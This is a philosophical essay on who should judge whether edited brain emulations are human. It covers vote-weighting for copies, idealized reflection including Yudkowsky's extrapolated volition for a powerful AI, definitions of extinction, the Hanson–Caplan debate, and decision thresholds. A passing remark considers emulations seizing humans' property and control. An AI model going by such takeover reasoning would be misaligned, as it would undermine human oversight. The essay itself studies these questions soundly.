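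Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested something similar with 17 AI models that answered questions about images. Five of them belonged to one family. In one test, the best model was right but lost the vote on 2.5% of the questions. Ordinary weighted voting scored zero on these questions, while voting within each family and then between families scored 26%. But the family method did slightly worse on easy questions. A refined version also lowered accuracy on another test, where two models, one of them the only member of its family, were usually wrong. Emulations would raise a further difficulty, because some might not have a single lineage. Emma, the imaginary tax worker built by averaging thousands of people's brain scans, would belong to all of their lineages or to none.

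Giving unedited emulations a separate vote would let them block a majority that an employer had edited to agree. But if the edited voters almost always approved, the unedited voters would in practice decide alone, and they might be a biased sample because firms had chosen which people to copy. Version A would have to vote with the edited minds, even though its one edit was small and Ines had asked for it. An emulation whose builders had quietly left out some biological feature might still pass as unedited.

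Constitutional limits would instead rule out some outcomes whoever won. A constitution could bar any majority from deleting B or forcing it to work, and could bar firms from creating new voters shortly before an election. Schwitzgebel, in *Debatable AI Persons*, considers "patchy" rights for minds that may or may not be persons, such as full rights to speak and travel and full protection from assault, but no right to vote or reproduce. He also considers giving a mind with a 15% chance of being a person 15% of a vote. That would do little about mass production, since 10,000 copies of B would still have 1,500 votes, more than all the unedited emulations.

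### The objection from possible persons

Under each of these rules, some minds that may be persons could lose political power they deserve. A copy of B might spend twenty years making its own friends and enemies and still have a ten-thousandth of a vote. If it disagreed with most of its lineage, voting by lineage would give its opinion no weight in the final count. Under separate voting its ballot might never change anything, and under patchy rights it might not get one. Schwitzgebel accepts that if such minds are persons, patchy rights would make them second-class citizens. In *Ideas wanted*, a discussion of democracy for emulations, one commenter saw little room for compromise, because giving every copy a vote would severely restrict copying and the alternative would leave a huge majority of copies without one.

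The formula for effective votes measures how much evidence the votes provide, but it doesn't answer this objection, because we don't normally distribute votes according to the evidence they add. Identical twins may agree about everything, but each has a vote, and nobody reduces a village's votes because all its residents read the same newspaper. If 10,000 copies of B are 10,000 persons, their agreement may be poor evidence that they are right, but each of them is still affected by the result.

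Shulman and Bostrom's best defence of vote-sharing is that we would accept it for ourselves if we could duplicate ourselves at will. That seems fair to someone who makes copies to win an election, but less fair to B's copies, who never chose to exist in such numbers. A limit on making new copies avoids part of this problem, because it takes nothing from any mind already running. It might deprive minds who would otherwise have existed, but philosophers disagree about whether failing to create someone can wrong them.

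## Would idealized reflection be a better judge?

Each judge considered so far has a weakness. B uses standards its employer installed, Ines has never lived as B, biological humans have money at stake, and copies repeat one another's mistakes. An obvious remedy is to ask what a mind would conclude if it were fully informed, reasoned well and had enough time. People do this on a small scale when they put off answering an upsetting letter because they trust themselves to write a better reply once they are calmer. Frankfurt's kind of endorsement comes from a mind as it is now, but an idealized judgment would come from a better-placed version of that mind, which usually doesn't exist.

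### Two versions of the proposal

In the 1980s the philosopher Peter Railton developed an influential version of idealized reflection. He imagines giving a person full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and removing every error in his reasoning. In Railton's view, what is good for the actual person is what this improved version of him would want him to want. One of his examples is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

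David Lewis's theory also requires experience. As Bostrom (2003) explains in *Transhumanist Values*, Lewis holds that something is one of your values exactly when you would *want to want* it if you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as you could. B wants to work, and its pride probably makes it want to keep wanting to. Under Lewis's theory, we would need to know whether B would still want this if it were perfectly acquainted with friendship, which takes more than a good description of it.

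Both are theories of what is good or valuable, so neither is directly about whether B is human. An idealized mind could still consider that question. Better information would help it with the factual parts, such as what B can still enjoy, but its judgment of what counts as a human psychology would depend partly on what it cared about.

### Values we may have without knowing it

Bostrom uses Lewis's theory to defend exploring "posthuman" lives. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), he calls a being posthuman if its health, thinking or emotional capacities greatly exceed what any current human could reach without new technology. We may be no better at imagining such a life than chimpanzees are at imagining ours. But on Lewis's theory, if we would want to want that life once we were properly acquainted with it, it is already among our values, so we can pursue it without giving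 them up.

Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, objects that this treats an unknown as a reason. Someone who has never tried kite-surfing can still have reasons to try it, because they know they like flying and taking risks. Existing preferences give no such reasons to pursue values that nobody can yet grasp. Vaccari also repeats Agar's objection that Lewis's theory can take values away as well as add them. Posthumans with a keener sense of smell might consider the scent of dog excrement a fine pleasure, but that gives today's parents no reason to want their children to love it.

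Bostrom's own illustration also includes a loss. He describes a person whose memory, health and ear for music gradually improve, and who at 170 plays games that present-day humans could not imagine. Early on, this person stops spending weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends, and finds new friends for more serious conversation. Bostrom counts this as an improvement, but the old friends might not.

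Vaccari's first objection seems too strong, because people often have good reason to investigate something they don't understand, and Bostrom recommends exploring carefully, in small steps. The objection is stronger against anyone who uses the theory to settle a case in advance. B's employer could say that Ines would want to want B's complete absorption in its work if she were acquainted with it, so the edit gave her something she already valued, but someone could say the same of almost any life. Bostrom might resist the employer's argument, since he thinks a person can survive large additions to their capacities more easily than large losses, and B's edit mostly removed things.

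### Extrapolating everyone at once

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea to all of humanity, as a goal for an extremely powerful AI. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out that he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. On harder questions, the AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act where those predicted wishes agreed, and give more weight to strong, settled wishes than to weak or confused ones.

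Yudkowsky warns that predictions of this kind can go wrong because the outcome is unpredictable, the person's wishes contradict one another, or the result is very hard to explain to the person as they are now. He would let wishes we can't yet understand block an action much more easily than prompt one. An extrapolated humanity that said "don't delete B" would therefore deserve more trust than one that said, for reasons nobody could follow, "make everyone like B".

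He also distinguishes "human", meaning what we are, from "humane", meaning what we, being human, wish we were. Envy is human but perhaps not humane, so an editor who removed it might make a mind more humane and slightly less typically human. If extrapolated humanity admired an edited mind, that would not settle whether the mind was human.

People might still disagree however far the AI extrapolated their wishes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, compares such disagreements to differences over pizza toppings, which the AI should leave alone. If humanity's extrapolated wishes about B stayed divided, the AI would give no ruling, and B would presumably stay at work.

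Somebody also has to decide whose wishes to extrapolate. Arbital proposes all living humans, including young children and people who have never heard of AI. It leaves out animals, the dead and intelligent beings elsewhere. It argues that if we ought to include them, the extrapolated wishes of living people will favor doing so, whereas including them from the start could lock in a mistake. A reader replies that one could argue equally well for counting everyone who has ever lived, or for weighting people by their present influence. Deciding whether emulations count as living humans would already answer part of the question about B. If all 10,000 copies of B counted, mass-produced voters would again be a problem.

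Leaving emulations out would make them depend on human goodwill. Arbital discusses the possibility that 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would approve of creating artificial people and hurting them. It suggests a single yes-or-no vote on the result, decided by what the project's contributors would want after extrapolation. If the vote were no, the AI would start again without the parts of people's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore others' welfare if they had the power to. B would have no part in that vote unless it had contributed to the project.

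One could instead extrapolate B alone. Yudkowsky opposes starting with separate individuals, partly because of infants. A six-month-old may have no wish to become an adult, so extrapolating its mind alone might produce a very clever infant. He suspects that most people would want to prevent this, but leaves open whether they would be right. B likewise has no wish for friends from which an extrapolation could start, but unlike the infant, B can argue with its rescuers.

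### Can one mind compare very different lives?

Railton's adviser has to understand every life it compares. In the 1990s the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati each argued that there may be no such adviser. Sobel pointed out that some experiences depend on not having had others. The experience of growing up Amish may include not knowing what else one could have done, and an adviser who remembers a hundred other lives can't feel that. The adviser could forget each life before trying the next, but it would have to recover all the memories at the end to compare them, and its opinion might depend on how it recovered them. B's absorption in its work may similarly depend on having nobody to miss.

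Rosati worried that an idealized adviser might lack authority. What people notice and enjoy depends on their personalities, so someone who could fully appreciate every kind of life might no longer share much of the personality of the person they were supposed to advise. A shy man who could feel all the pleasures of a politician's life would no longer be very shy, and it is unclear why the original man should defer to this changed version of himself.

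A reader's comment on Arbital mentions another of Sobel's objections, that a perfected adviser might find the actual person's life so limited that it would recommend death. The reader suggests giving the adviser only the knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time. The adviser would then see the person as misinformed rather than hopeless. This works better for Ines than for B, because B could learn facts about friendship but might never regain the wish for it through study.

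Perhaps the best reply to Sobel and Rosati is that a useful adviser doesn't need to understand every possible life. B's case mainly involves two, and emulation would let separate copies live them and report to a third. The third copy would still weigh the reports from its own point of view, so the comparison would not be perfectly neutral. But the reports could correct plain mistakes, for instance if Ines assumed that B was secretly miserable.

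### Why idealize at all?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why a theory of value should prefer improved attitudes to actual ones. We trust people who read a clock in good light more than people who read it in the dark, because the light helps them get the time right, and the time doesn't depend on them. Someone who thinks values are equally independent of us can defend careful reflection in the same way. But Railton and Lewis say that a person's attitudes *make* things good for that person, which leaves no independent fact for improved attitudes to get right. Unless they have another reason to idealize, doing so looks like a way to avoid embarrassing results.

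Sobel has replied that information lets people respond to a thing as it really is. A man who reaches for a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin, does not want to drink petrol. Others compare values to colours, since we still take a coat to the window to see its colour even if colours depend on how things look to us. Enoch was not persuaded, and answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

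Sobel's reply is convincing about the petrol, but B may know exactly what happens at a dinner with friends and still not want to go. To change B's mind, the idealization would have to add something besides facts, such as warmth or a vivid imagination, and that addition would need its own justification.

Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, would drop the ideal conditions. Philosophers who base wellbeing on people's attitudes often add such conditions to handle cases of oppressed people who have come to want very little. Lemaire argues that it is a mistake to erase or replace the attitudes these people actually have. He also thinks a simpler theory without idealization can explain why their wellbeing should not be limited to getting the little they have learned to want. This is easiest to see when people still have other attitudes. A villager who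 has never thought of demanding clean water may still hate being ill. B is a harder case for such a theory because the technicians may have removed B's other attitudes too.

### Different routes to different ends

Even a clear and well-justified procedure might not lead to a single answer. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with tiny machines that bounce light around in patterns. The machines are probably not conscious, and galaxy Joe can't explain their appeal to anyone with an ordinary brain. He says it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. The actual Carlsmith has to decide whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone badly wrong. Agar defends present values, so he would presumably let the actual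 Carlsmith keep his own preference for the puppies.

The order in which people learn things may also matter. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Those readers think they have seen the truth, but an altruist who hears about the book beforehand may think it brainwashes people. Someone who had already read a lot of moral philosophy might find the novel unconvincing, while someone who read the novel first might never read the philosophy.

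A person's present attitudes often can't settle which procedure for reflection to use, because people are torn about how to reflect, just as they are torn about what to want. It also seems arbitrary to give opinions about reflection priority over everything else a person cares about. Choosing the procedure that one's idealized self would choose doesn't help either, because many procedures would lead the people who went through them to endorse them. Carlsmith says that if he could brainwash someone into caring only about paperclips, he could probably also make them regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. B's employer could do much the same by also editing B to believe that the best thinking happens at work.

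Carlsmith takes seriously the reply that all this may matter less than it seems. Many routes of reflection might converge. Even if they don't, hardly any plausible version of him would devote his life to eating bricks, so his possible selves can still jointly rule some things out. He ends up treating them as advisers he may or may not follow. That seems sensible for someone planning his own life, but it doesn't settle B's case, because Ines and B might listen to the same advisers and follow different ones.

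Emulation would at least let someone test for convergence by running twenty copies of Ines, giving each the same books in a different order, and seeing whether they came to agree about B. If they did, the reading order probably wouldn't matter much for Ines, although copies of B might still agree on a different answer.

### Starting from Ines or from B

Yudkowsky writes that an extrapolation has to start "from the foothills of your current self". B's case has at least two possible starting points. A simple model helps show when the choice between them matters.

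Let *w* be the weight that a mind gives to rest, from 0 to 1, and let *g* be the weight that good reasons support. At each step of reflection, the mind moves some fraction *a* of the way from *w* towards *g*:

new *w* = *w* + *a*(*g* − *w*)

After *n* steps, the distance between *w* and *g* is (1 − *a*)ⁿ times its starting value. The distance shrinks towards zero if *a* is between 0 and 1, and reaches zero in one step if *a* is 1.

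Suppose Ines starts at 0.8 and B at 0. Good reasons support a weight of 0.6 for everyone in the first three columns below, but only 0.1 for B in the last column.

| Steps of reflection | Ines (*a* = 0.2) | B, if only its values changed (*a* = 0.2) | B, if reasons can't move it (*a* = 0) | B, if its own *g* is 0.1 (*a* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
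| 5 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

If the edit changed only B's present values, reflection eventually reaches the same verdict whether it starts from Ines or from B. Ines changes her mind too, because she began by giving rest more weight than the reasons supported, so the idealized verdict is not simply the one she started with.

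If the edit set *a* to 0, B stays where the employer put it, however long it reflects. In the last column, B responds to reasons as well as Ines does, but what counts as a good reason depends on where a mind starts, perhaps because reasons to rest depend on what else one cares about. Ines settles at 0.6 and B at 0.1, and neither has made a mistake.

The model assumes that *g* exists independently of B's reflection, which Enoch says these theories can't assume. If B's good is whatever B's reflection would arrive at, setting *a* to 0 makes the employer's choice of values correct for B by definition. Railton or Lewis could answer that an ideal reasoner must be able to respond to reasons, so the idealization would have to repair *a* first. But then somebody has to decide what value of *a* counts as repaired. Lewis's demand for acquaintance raises a similar difficulty. If B can't be perfectly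 acquainted with friendship without wanting friends again, idealizing B would undo part of the edit before B had considered anything.

### Editing a mind's response to reasons

A mind whose wants have been changed still has some chance of changing back by itself, but changing how it responds to reasons can remove that chance, even if its values are untouched at first. Suppose technicians left all of Ines's wishes alone but set *a* to 0. She would seem normal on the day of the edit, but twenty years later she would still want exactly the same things, whatever she had learned since.

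An employer would not need to lower *a* all the way to 0. If *a* were 0.001, B would eventually reach 0.6, but it would take about 693 steps to get halfway. After 20 steps it would be at only about 0.01, which in practice is hardly different from never moving.

Testing B's intelligence would not reveal such an edit. B might understand and accurately summarise every argument for taking a day off yet feel no inclination to take one, much as a smoker can explain the case for quitting and keep smoking. A better test would be whether B responds to reasons on other subjects. Suppose B learned that one of its favourite clients was cheating pensioners. If it lost its enthusiasm for that client's accounts but never responded to reasons for rest, that would suggest that the technicians had disabled its response to one kind of reason.

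But it would not prove it, because a mind that has already reached *g* doesn't move either. An emulation might also have only weak reasons to rest, since it has no muscles to recover. The record of the edit might settle the matter if the technicians understood what they had changed.

This kind of edit may also matter more to whether B is human. Many people are stubborn or care little for holidays, but nearly everyone's desires shift a little in response to what they learn. If no reason could ever change any of B's desires, B would be further from ordinary human psychology than a mind that loved work but might one day tire of it.

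### Someone has to run it

To work out what an idealized mind would conclude, someone has to choose the starting mind, the facts and experiences to give it, and when the reflection should stop. Carlsmith notes that any stopping point seems arbitrary. If ten copies of him thought for a thousand years, he could still ask why there weren't a hundred. For B, the person choosing might well be an employee of the firm that made it.

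Running the procedure would raise its own problems. Yudkowsky addresses whether a detailed enough prediction of a person would itself be a person. He thinks rougher predictions might be enough for humanity as a whole. With an emulation, the most direct way to learn what B would think after a century of reflection is to let a copy of B reflect for a century, and that copy would have its own interests.

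Someone would then have to interpret the answer. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and say only yes or no. This might catch a disastrous error. But he also imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, when even most abolitionists among them would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A Last Judge would have to accept some shocking outcomes, since rejecting them all would make present opinion the standard again, but one who accepted everything would be no safeguard.

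Yudkowsky trusts people with much less of this power than he would give a well-built AI. He thinks a person acting for someone else should not extrapolate beyond what that other person would readily agree to, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering for others' own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision should stand. Under this rule, Ines should not restore B's old wishes over its objections merely because she is sure that a wiser B would thank her. Nor should the employer refuse B an evening off, if B ever asked for one, on the grounds that a wiser B would rather work.

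## How would the choice of judge change the classification of a future?

A ruling on Version B would also settle what to call some possible futures. Suppose the last biological humans die and leave behind a busy, prosperous world of billions of emulations that remember human childhoods but want nothing except work. Whether humanity has survived or gone extinct then depends on whether those minds are human.

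### Definitions of extinction

Sauchelli observes that writers on existential risk rarely explain in detail who counts as "humanity" or "us". If some AIs could be part of "us", a future in which only they survive might not always count as our extinction.

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition doesn't mention a species, so a world of minds like B would not count as annihilation. It could still count as a permanent and drastic loss of potential.

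In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord also defines existential catastrophe by lost potential. Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’* quotes him explaining that he talks about humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If we give rise to "new kinds of moral agents", he wants the word "humanity" to include them. B would probably qualify if it could still see that a client was cheating pensioners and refuse to help.

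Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why the end of the human species is a poor definition of existential catastrophe. The species will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only a premature end could be the catastrophe. Even a premature end need not be bad from an impartial point of view if beings with our intelligence and capacity for wellbeing took our place. She thinks the best definition based on extinction is the premature end of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. By that standard, a future of Bostrom's mindless outsourcers counts as extinction, but a future of his drudges does not.

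This still leaves out disasters that nobody would call extinction, such as a permanent world dictatorship under which most people live badly. Greaves therefore considers definitions based on lost value, which count roughly any event about as bad as premature extinction as an existential catastrophe. One version counts the value that an event actually destroys. On the day the last biological human died, a judge using this version could not be sure how to classify a world of minds like B, because those minds might restore their wish for friends a thousand years later. Another version counts *expected* value, the average across possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The judge could then call the change a catastrophe immediately if a recovery looked unlikely. Under either version, someone would still have to decide how good a life of contented work is.

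Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On her view, even if uploads could do everything humans do, humanity would still have ended, so a world full of minds like Version A would be no better than extinction. She appeals to kinship, arguing that it matters to us that our own kind makes the discoveries, even though it may make no difference to the universe who does. This makes the answer depend on who is judging, because an emulation of Ines might feel kinship with other emulations as well as with her biological sister.

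Finneron-Burns doesn't think a body is sufficient either. She imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason, and concludes that humanity would have ended even though the species lived on. A virus that gave every biological human B's desires would be a harder case, because people could still reason, but someone would have to decide whether they were flourishing.

*Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) points out that two people can both oppose "human extinction" even if one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other to replace it. Finneron-Burns cites an article in which Derek Shiller argues that because artificial minds would live much better lives, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and give them the resources. Torres says views like this are pro-extinctionist if "humanity" means our species.

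Torres also distinguishes going extinct from being extinct. Some people think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths along the way. They would have little objection to a world of emulations that came about because biological humans stopped having children. Others, including Parfit, care more about the future people who would never exist. Parfit thought a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because only the first would prevent all later generations. But if emulations count as later generations, a war that killed every biological human and spared the emulations would not be worse for that reason.

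### When the author of a forecasting question is the judge

Forecasting questions need a definition of "human" because someone eventually has to decide which forecasts were right. Whoever writes the question usually chooses that definition long before there is anything to judge.

About 1,800 people have contributed to the question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) on the forecasting site Metaculus, and their combined estimate is 1%. A forecaster who expected everyone to upload by 2090 could not answer such a question without knowing whether emulations counted as human.

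An extinction question on the prediction market Manifold covers only biological humans. One commenter noted that if everyone uploaded, the answer would be "yes", and people who had bet on extinction could collect their winnings.

Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* makes the opposite choice. It counts any non-biological successors that biological humans "voluntarily turned into", which makes consent part of the definition of humanity. Ines asked for Version A's edit, so A might count if she also agreed to the scan. B might not count, even if someone who freely chose an identical edit did. The author plans to settle the market by polling experts in 2100, possibly including superintelligences. In a world of minds like B, all the available experts might have had B's edit.

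The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked experts and skilled forecasters about threats to humanity. Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the tournament defined "extinction" as a human population below 5,000. If only biological humans counted, humanity would be classified as extinct in a world with 4,000 of them and ten billion emulations.

A follow-up project defined existential catastrophe more broadly, as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by Jhrosenberg, a member of the team. In such a collapse, the world economy would stay below $1 trillion a year, or the human population below one million, for at least a million years. Minds like B would easily keep the economy above that threshold, and Bostrom's mindless outsourcers might too, but whether they counted toward the population threshold would depend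 on whether they were human.

### Hanson and Caplan

In June 2016, on Econlib, Caplan asked Hanson to rate three things from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the Earth as it is, the age of emulations that Hanson's book describes, and the same age if it ended in human extinction within a year. Hanson took the questions to be about the value of the entire future. He gave 2 to humans continuing without AI until they naturally died out, and 5 to reaching the emulation stage, which would offer a decent chance of continuing further. He still gave 4.9 if biological humans died out a year later.

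Caplan replied on Econlib that their extinction would be "the worst thing that ever happened", and that even an infinite population of emulations would not make up for it. Hanson answered that losing 0.1 points would be a huge harm if the future as a whole was hugely valuable. On his scale, though, that loss is only a thirtieth of the gain from reaching the emulation stage.

Much of the dispute is about consciousness. In a second reply to Hanson, titled *The Age of Em* after the book, Caplan says that ignoring biological humans once trillions of emulations exist would make sense if the emulations were literally conscious, but not otherwise. Hanson finds it bizarre to think that only creatures made of certain atoms can be conscious or have moral value. One of Caplan's readers suggested a good test case: everyone wakes up tomorrow inside a computer, mentally unchanged and able to buy a robot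 body for next to nothing. People who think the computers would feel nothing should find this as bad as any other extinction, while those who think they would feel what we feel might not mind much.

The two economists also disagree about whose future it would be. Hanson calls emulations our descendants, while Caplan says on Econlib that he takes "descendants" to mean biological humans and believes almost everyone else does too.

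Caplan and Hanson also seem to imagine different emulations, Caplan something like Version C and Hanson something closer to an unedited Ines. Hanson reports in *Caplan Debate Status* that Caplan checked five random pages of the book and judged it 80% wrong. Hanson counted only 63% from the same list, and attributed half of that to Caplan's belief that emulations would be literally robot-like, with no personality in a human sense and no disagreements. Part of their dispute might disappear if they rated the same future.

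Caplan adds that Hanson would surely be horrified to see robots kill everyone he knows. Hanson could agree and still keep his rating of 4.9 because, in Torres's terms, the horror is about going extinct, while the rating is mostly about what comes afterwards.

### Three futures, five judges

To compare the judges, suppose that firms scan people worldwide and give every scan the same edit that produced one of Ines's versions. Biological humans then stop having children and die out peacefully. The judges have no killing to condemn, so they can disagree only about the edited minds that remain.

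| Judge | Everyone is like A | Everyone is like B | Everyone is like C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited minds | Survival | Survival | Survival |
| The unedited originals | Probably survival | Probably a loss comparable to extinction | Probably a loss comparable to extinction |
| Biological humans, ruling before they die out | Indeterminate, because they disagree about whether bodies matter | Probably extinction | Probably extinction |
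| A majority of emulations | Survival | Survival | Survival |
| Idealized reflection | Probably survival | Indeterminate, because it may depend on the starting mind | Indeterminate, because it may depend on the starting mind |

These classifications are guesses about what each judge would say. Two judges classify every future as survival, but they are in effect the same judge, because all the voters in these worlds are edited minds. Counting votes by lineage would not change this, since every lineage has had the same edit.

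In a future of only edited minds, the originals could disagree with the edited minds only if someone started the originals' stored copies. Those copies would then live in that future too, so it would no longer contain only edited minds. Biological humans would have to judge in advance, perhaps decades before anyone knew what a world of edited minds was like.

For a world of minds like A, judges would disagree almost entirely about whether being human requires a biological body, and the edit would hardly matter. For the other two worlds, even people who accept emulations as human may disagree about whether the minds are human.

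### Four questions behind one label

Did the species end? It did in all three futures, and any judge could establish this by counting.

People can lose control without dying out, as they would under a permanent dictatorship, and they can keep control without doing any work. Caplan compares biological humans in Hanson's scenario to shareholders, who are outnumbered by workers but ultimately in charge. He doubts that humans would stay in charge if Hanson were right, because emulations would experience millennia in one calendar year. Even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing the humans' property, the risk would be around 40% a year. In a world of minds like B, the inhabitants might hold every public office, but it would be odd to say that they were in control if they never wanted to change anything their former employers had arranged.

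Whether potential was lost depends on what could still happen. If the unedited originals were still in storage, someone in a world of minds like B could restart them and let them build a different society, but probably nobody there would want to. Greaves suggests that losing potential, on the best understanding of the term, is equivalent to losing expected value. On that view, an archive that nobody is likely to open preserves very little potential. Recovery seems even less likely with minds like C, which don't remember ever wanting anything else.

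A judge might ask whether the inhabitants live well. Finneron-Burns imagines a future in which biological humans survive but all live wretchedly, and suspects that most people would not say humanity had survived. A world of minds like B could have no biological humans but mostly pleasant days. Someone who cared only about pleasure might prefer that world to the present while agreeing that the species had ended and that nobody was really in control.

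If a judge says only "extinction" or "survival", listeners must guess which of these questions the judge is answering. Evidence about one question may also be irrelevant to another. For instance, proof that B enjoys its work would help show how well the inhabitants live, but not whether they could change course.

### Acting while the judges disagree

A government might have to decide how to treat B before people agreed on whether B was human. It could start by comparing the harm of wrongly treating B as human with the harm of wrongly treating B as not human.

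Let *p* be the probability that a group of minds is human. Let *F* be the cost of wrongly treating them as human, and *M* the cost of wrongly treating them as not human. If the government includes them, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it excludes them, its expected cost is *pM*. Inclusion is better when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which gives:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Suppose the government must decide whether to give B pay, free time and protection from deletion. If it does and B isn't human, it has wasted some money, and it can stop later. If it doesn't and B is human, an employer may work a human for years without pay and then delete them. If the second mistake is 19 times as bad as the first, *F* is 1 and *M* is 19, so the government should protect B if the probability that B is human is above 5%.

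Now suppose the decision is whether to let minds like B permanently replace biological humans. If they aren't human, approval ends humanity, and nobody may be left who would want to undo it. If they are human, refusal delays any benefits of the larger population, but a later government could still approve. If wrongly approving is 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing (*F* = 99, *M* = 1), approval requires a probability above 99% that these minds are human.

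The numbers are invented, and so are the probabilities in the next table, which shows how four judges might apply the two thresholds.

| Judge | Probability that B is human | Protect B? (threshold 5%) | Approve permanent replacement? (threshold 99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological humans | 20% | Yes | No |
| The unedited Ines | 40% | Yes | No |
| A majority of emulations | 70% | Yes | No |
| Version B | 99.9% | Yes | Yes |

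All four agree that B should be protected, so the government can protect B without first deciding which of them is right about it. Protecting B as if it were human is also consistent with refusing to let minds like B replace everyone else.

The last row shows how a high threshold can fail. An employer could have made B nearly certain as well as proud, so requiring 99% confidence offers little protection if B is the judge.

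Judges can also disagree about how bad each mistake would be. Hanson's ratings suggest a much lower threshold for replacement. If the emulations count, a future in which they replace us gets 4.9, and one in which humans never develop AI gets 2, so refusing forever loses 2.9 points. If they don't count, and we rate a future without anyone who matters as 0, approving loses 2 points. The threshold is then 2 ÷ 4.9, or about 41%. Hanson made no such calculation, and a refusal that a later government could reverse would lose less than 2.9 points, which would raise the threshold. Caplan would set a much higher threshold, and if no number of emulations could make up for the loss of biological humans, no probability would be high enough.

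If what counts as "human" is partly for somebody to decide, *p* could instead be the probability that the minds have whatever makes human survival worth wanting. The judges would then have to say what that is.

Refusing is not always the cautious choice. If an asteroid were certain to kill every biological human next year, and only minds like B could survive it, humanity would lose almost nothing more by allowing them to carry on. *F* and the threshold would both be close to zero.

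Biological extinction might also be reversible. One of Caplan's readers suggested that a civilisation able to scan brains could assemble a human genome, make synthetic egg and sperm cells, and bring people back. Wrongly approving a replacement would then do less harm, but only if we could expect the emulations to want people back, and minds like B might never have a reason to try.

### Ways to combine the judges

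A government could also give several judges a formal role. Suppose it consults five judges whose mistakes are unrelated, and each approves 90% of the proposals it should approve and 30% of those it shouldn't.

| Rule | Chance of approving a bad proposal | Chance of approving a good proposal |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 30% | 90% |
| A majority of the five | 16% | 99% |
| All five must agree | 0.2% | 59% |
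| Any one of the five is enough | 83% | over 99.9% |

Unanimity suits a permanent replacement, because a bad proposal would almost never pass, and a good one that fails can be proposed again later. It would be a poor rule for basic protection, since one stubborn judge could deny it to a human mind. For protection, it would be better to require approval from only one judge. That rule would often protect minds that weren't human, but this may be acceptable if protecting them by mistake does little harm.

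Unanimity gives every judge a veto. A government could instead give a veto to one group, such as biological humans. This would protect them from being outvoted by mass-produced emulations, but they might use it to defend their investments. A veto's effect also depends on what happens if nobody acts. It can stop humans from being replaced, but it can also block protection for B and leave B with its employer.

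The five candidates in this dispute would not behave like the independent judges in the table. B's agreement would add almost nothing to a unanimous vote, and someone would have to guess the verdict of idealized reflection before it could be counted. Once biological humans had died out, a rule requiring their agreement would either block every later decision or lapse.

A third rule would make sure that some unedited minds could always object. A law might require that thousands of them, copied from very different people, keep running on hardware that no employer controls. They would have access to the records of every edit and enough income that they wouldn't need to please anyone. If a set number of them objected to a new kind of edit, firms would have to stop using it for, say, ten years. During that time, nobody could delete the stored originals of the people concerned.

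This would make mistakes easier to correct, and so reduce *F*, the harm from wrongly approving an edit. If *F* fell from 99 to 4 while *M* stayed at 1, the threshold would fall from 99% to 80%. But the rule would work only if the objectors could stop an edit. A group that could complain but not delay anything would leave *F* almost unchanged, and a firm might cite the group as proof that somebody had checked.

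Unedited minds would still change through ordinary experience. After fifty years among minds like B, they might come to think that wanting an evening off was childish. To guard against this, officials could start a few stored copies every decade and ask them what they thought before they adjusted. The copies would notice losses that everyone else had stopped noticing, but they would also be shocked by harmless changes, so their objections should probably cause a delay rather than a permanent ban. Being started would also be hard on the copies. Ines would wake expecting to see her friends, and might find that none of them wanted to see her anymore.
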